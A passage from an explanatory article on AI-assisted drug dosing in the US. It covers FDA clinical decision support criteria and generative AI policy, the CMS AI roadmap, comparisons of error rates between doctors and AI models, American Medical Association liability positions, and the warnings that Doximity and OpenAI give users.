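| It displays or analyses medical information | Meets it with the patient's details and the drug label |
| It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional | Meets it if it offers options, but a single dose is harder to classify |
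| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Meets it if the tool shows the relevant label text, weight and creatinine |

The third criterion matters most for dosing because a doctor usually wants one dose, not a list. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. Under its 2026 guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives one clinically appropriate output and meets the other criteria, though it still considers such software a device. FDA slides call this an enforcement discretion policy.

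For the 82-year-old, the label gives one treatment dose, so a tool that recommends 60 mg once a day and shows its source would probably qualify under the policy. At a clearance of 12 mL/min, however, the US and European labels disagree. If both recommendations are clinically appropriate, a tool that presents only one may not qualify.

A dose check that silently replaced the original dose would have a weaker case for exemption than one that showed both doses, because the doctor couldn't review the reasoning.

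The exemption doesn't cover software for patients. FDA applies its existing digital health policies to patient software that meets the definition of a device, and has cleared several apps that calculate insulin doses for people with diabetes. Whether a chatbot is a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company that sells a general-use model and disclaims medical use can argue that the model isn't a device, even if millions of people ask it about doses.

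The FDA may change its approach to generative AI. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper for public comment. The proposed framework assesses how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A tool that shows a doctor a dose would rank lower on independence than one that places the order itself, although a wrong dose would be equally harmful. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. Device makers want the agency to keep its current methods and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk.

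### The November roadmap

On 13 November 2026, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, posted an eight-page plan called *A Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*. It proposes that clinical AI should meet a "better than today" standard for safety and effectiveness, start with lower-risk uses and gain autonomy as evidence accumulates. Bettelheim reports in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (2026) that the government also wants to pay for AI-enabled care according to outcomes, for example in managing chronic disease. The plan doesn't require anyone to use AI. According to the clinicians' newsletter Loading Dose AI, in *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (2026), it also creates no billing code.

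Whether AI dosing is "better than today" depends on what the government counts. Dornan and colleagues (2009) found errors in 8.9% of 124,260 medication orders in English hospitals, nearly four times the 2.3% that Doximity reported for AI models. But they rated fewer than 2% of those errors potentially lethal, while Doximity rated 40% of the models' errors either serious or potentially lethal, which is a broader category. AI could make fewer errors than doctors but more dangerous ones. The English figure also includes mistakes unrelated to doses, so a fair comparison would give doctors and AI the same cases and count the errors that remain after the usual checks.

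More autonomy would also remove some of those checks. Utah is already testing AI prescription refills (Landi, 2026, *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions*). Even a seemingly low-risk refill of a dose that a clinician once approved may now be too high if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since then, so a person or system has to request a new blood test.

According to the newsletter Loading Dose AI, the FDA may assess some AI devices by competency, much as hospitals assess physicians' credentials. The newsletter also notes that the government's roadmap relies heavily on evidence from benchmarks and simulated cases. It adds that the roadmap has only two sentences on liability, in which the government predicts that clearer pathways will "naturally lead to clearer ownership of liability".

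### Who is liable for a wrong dose?

In an October 2026 issue brief, the American Medical Association divided responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. It argued that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of the technology is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

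In November the association adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient, provided the physician used it as intended and exercised sound judgement. If a hospital or insurer requires the tool, it should share liability with the vendor. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. None of this is law, and the association has an obvious interest in protecting its members, but disclosure would help anyone choosing a dosing tool.

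The association also seeks protection for physicians who decline an AI recommendation. *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes research with mock juries, which found that disagreeing with AI could make a doctor more likely to lose a malpractice case. If doctors expect juries to react this way, they have a legal reason to accept a dose they doubt, in addition to any automation bias.

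Courts haven't settled how far vendors are responsible. In an Alabama wrongful death case over heart-screening software, the developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do. A company's terms may still matter a great deal.

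### What the companies tell users

Doximity tells clinicians on a help page for Ask to "always review and verify clinical outputs" and warns of occasional hallucinations. On the same page, it suggests keeping Ask open during a patient call to "quickly look up dosing". Both pieces of advice are reasonable on their own, but a doctor has little time to verify a dose during a call, even with a drug monograph above the answer.

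OpenAI gives broader warnings. In its December 2024 terms of use, it told ChatGPT users not to rely on output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", or as a substitute for professional advice. In its October 2025 usage policies, it also barred people from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A doctor who uses ChatGPT is a licensed professional, but a parent who asks it how much ibuprofen to give a child has only the warning as a safeguard.

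These instructions could undermine the protection that the American Medical Association wants. If a doctor copies a wrong dose from Ask during a call without checking it, Doximity could argue that the doctor didn't use the product as intended. The doctor could reply that Doximity had suggested using Ask to look up doses quickly.
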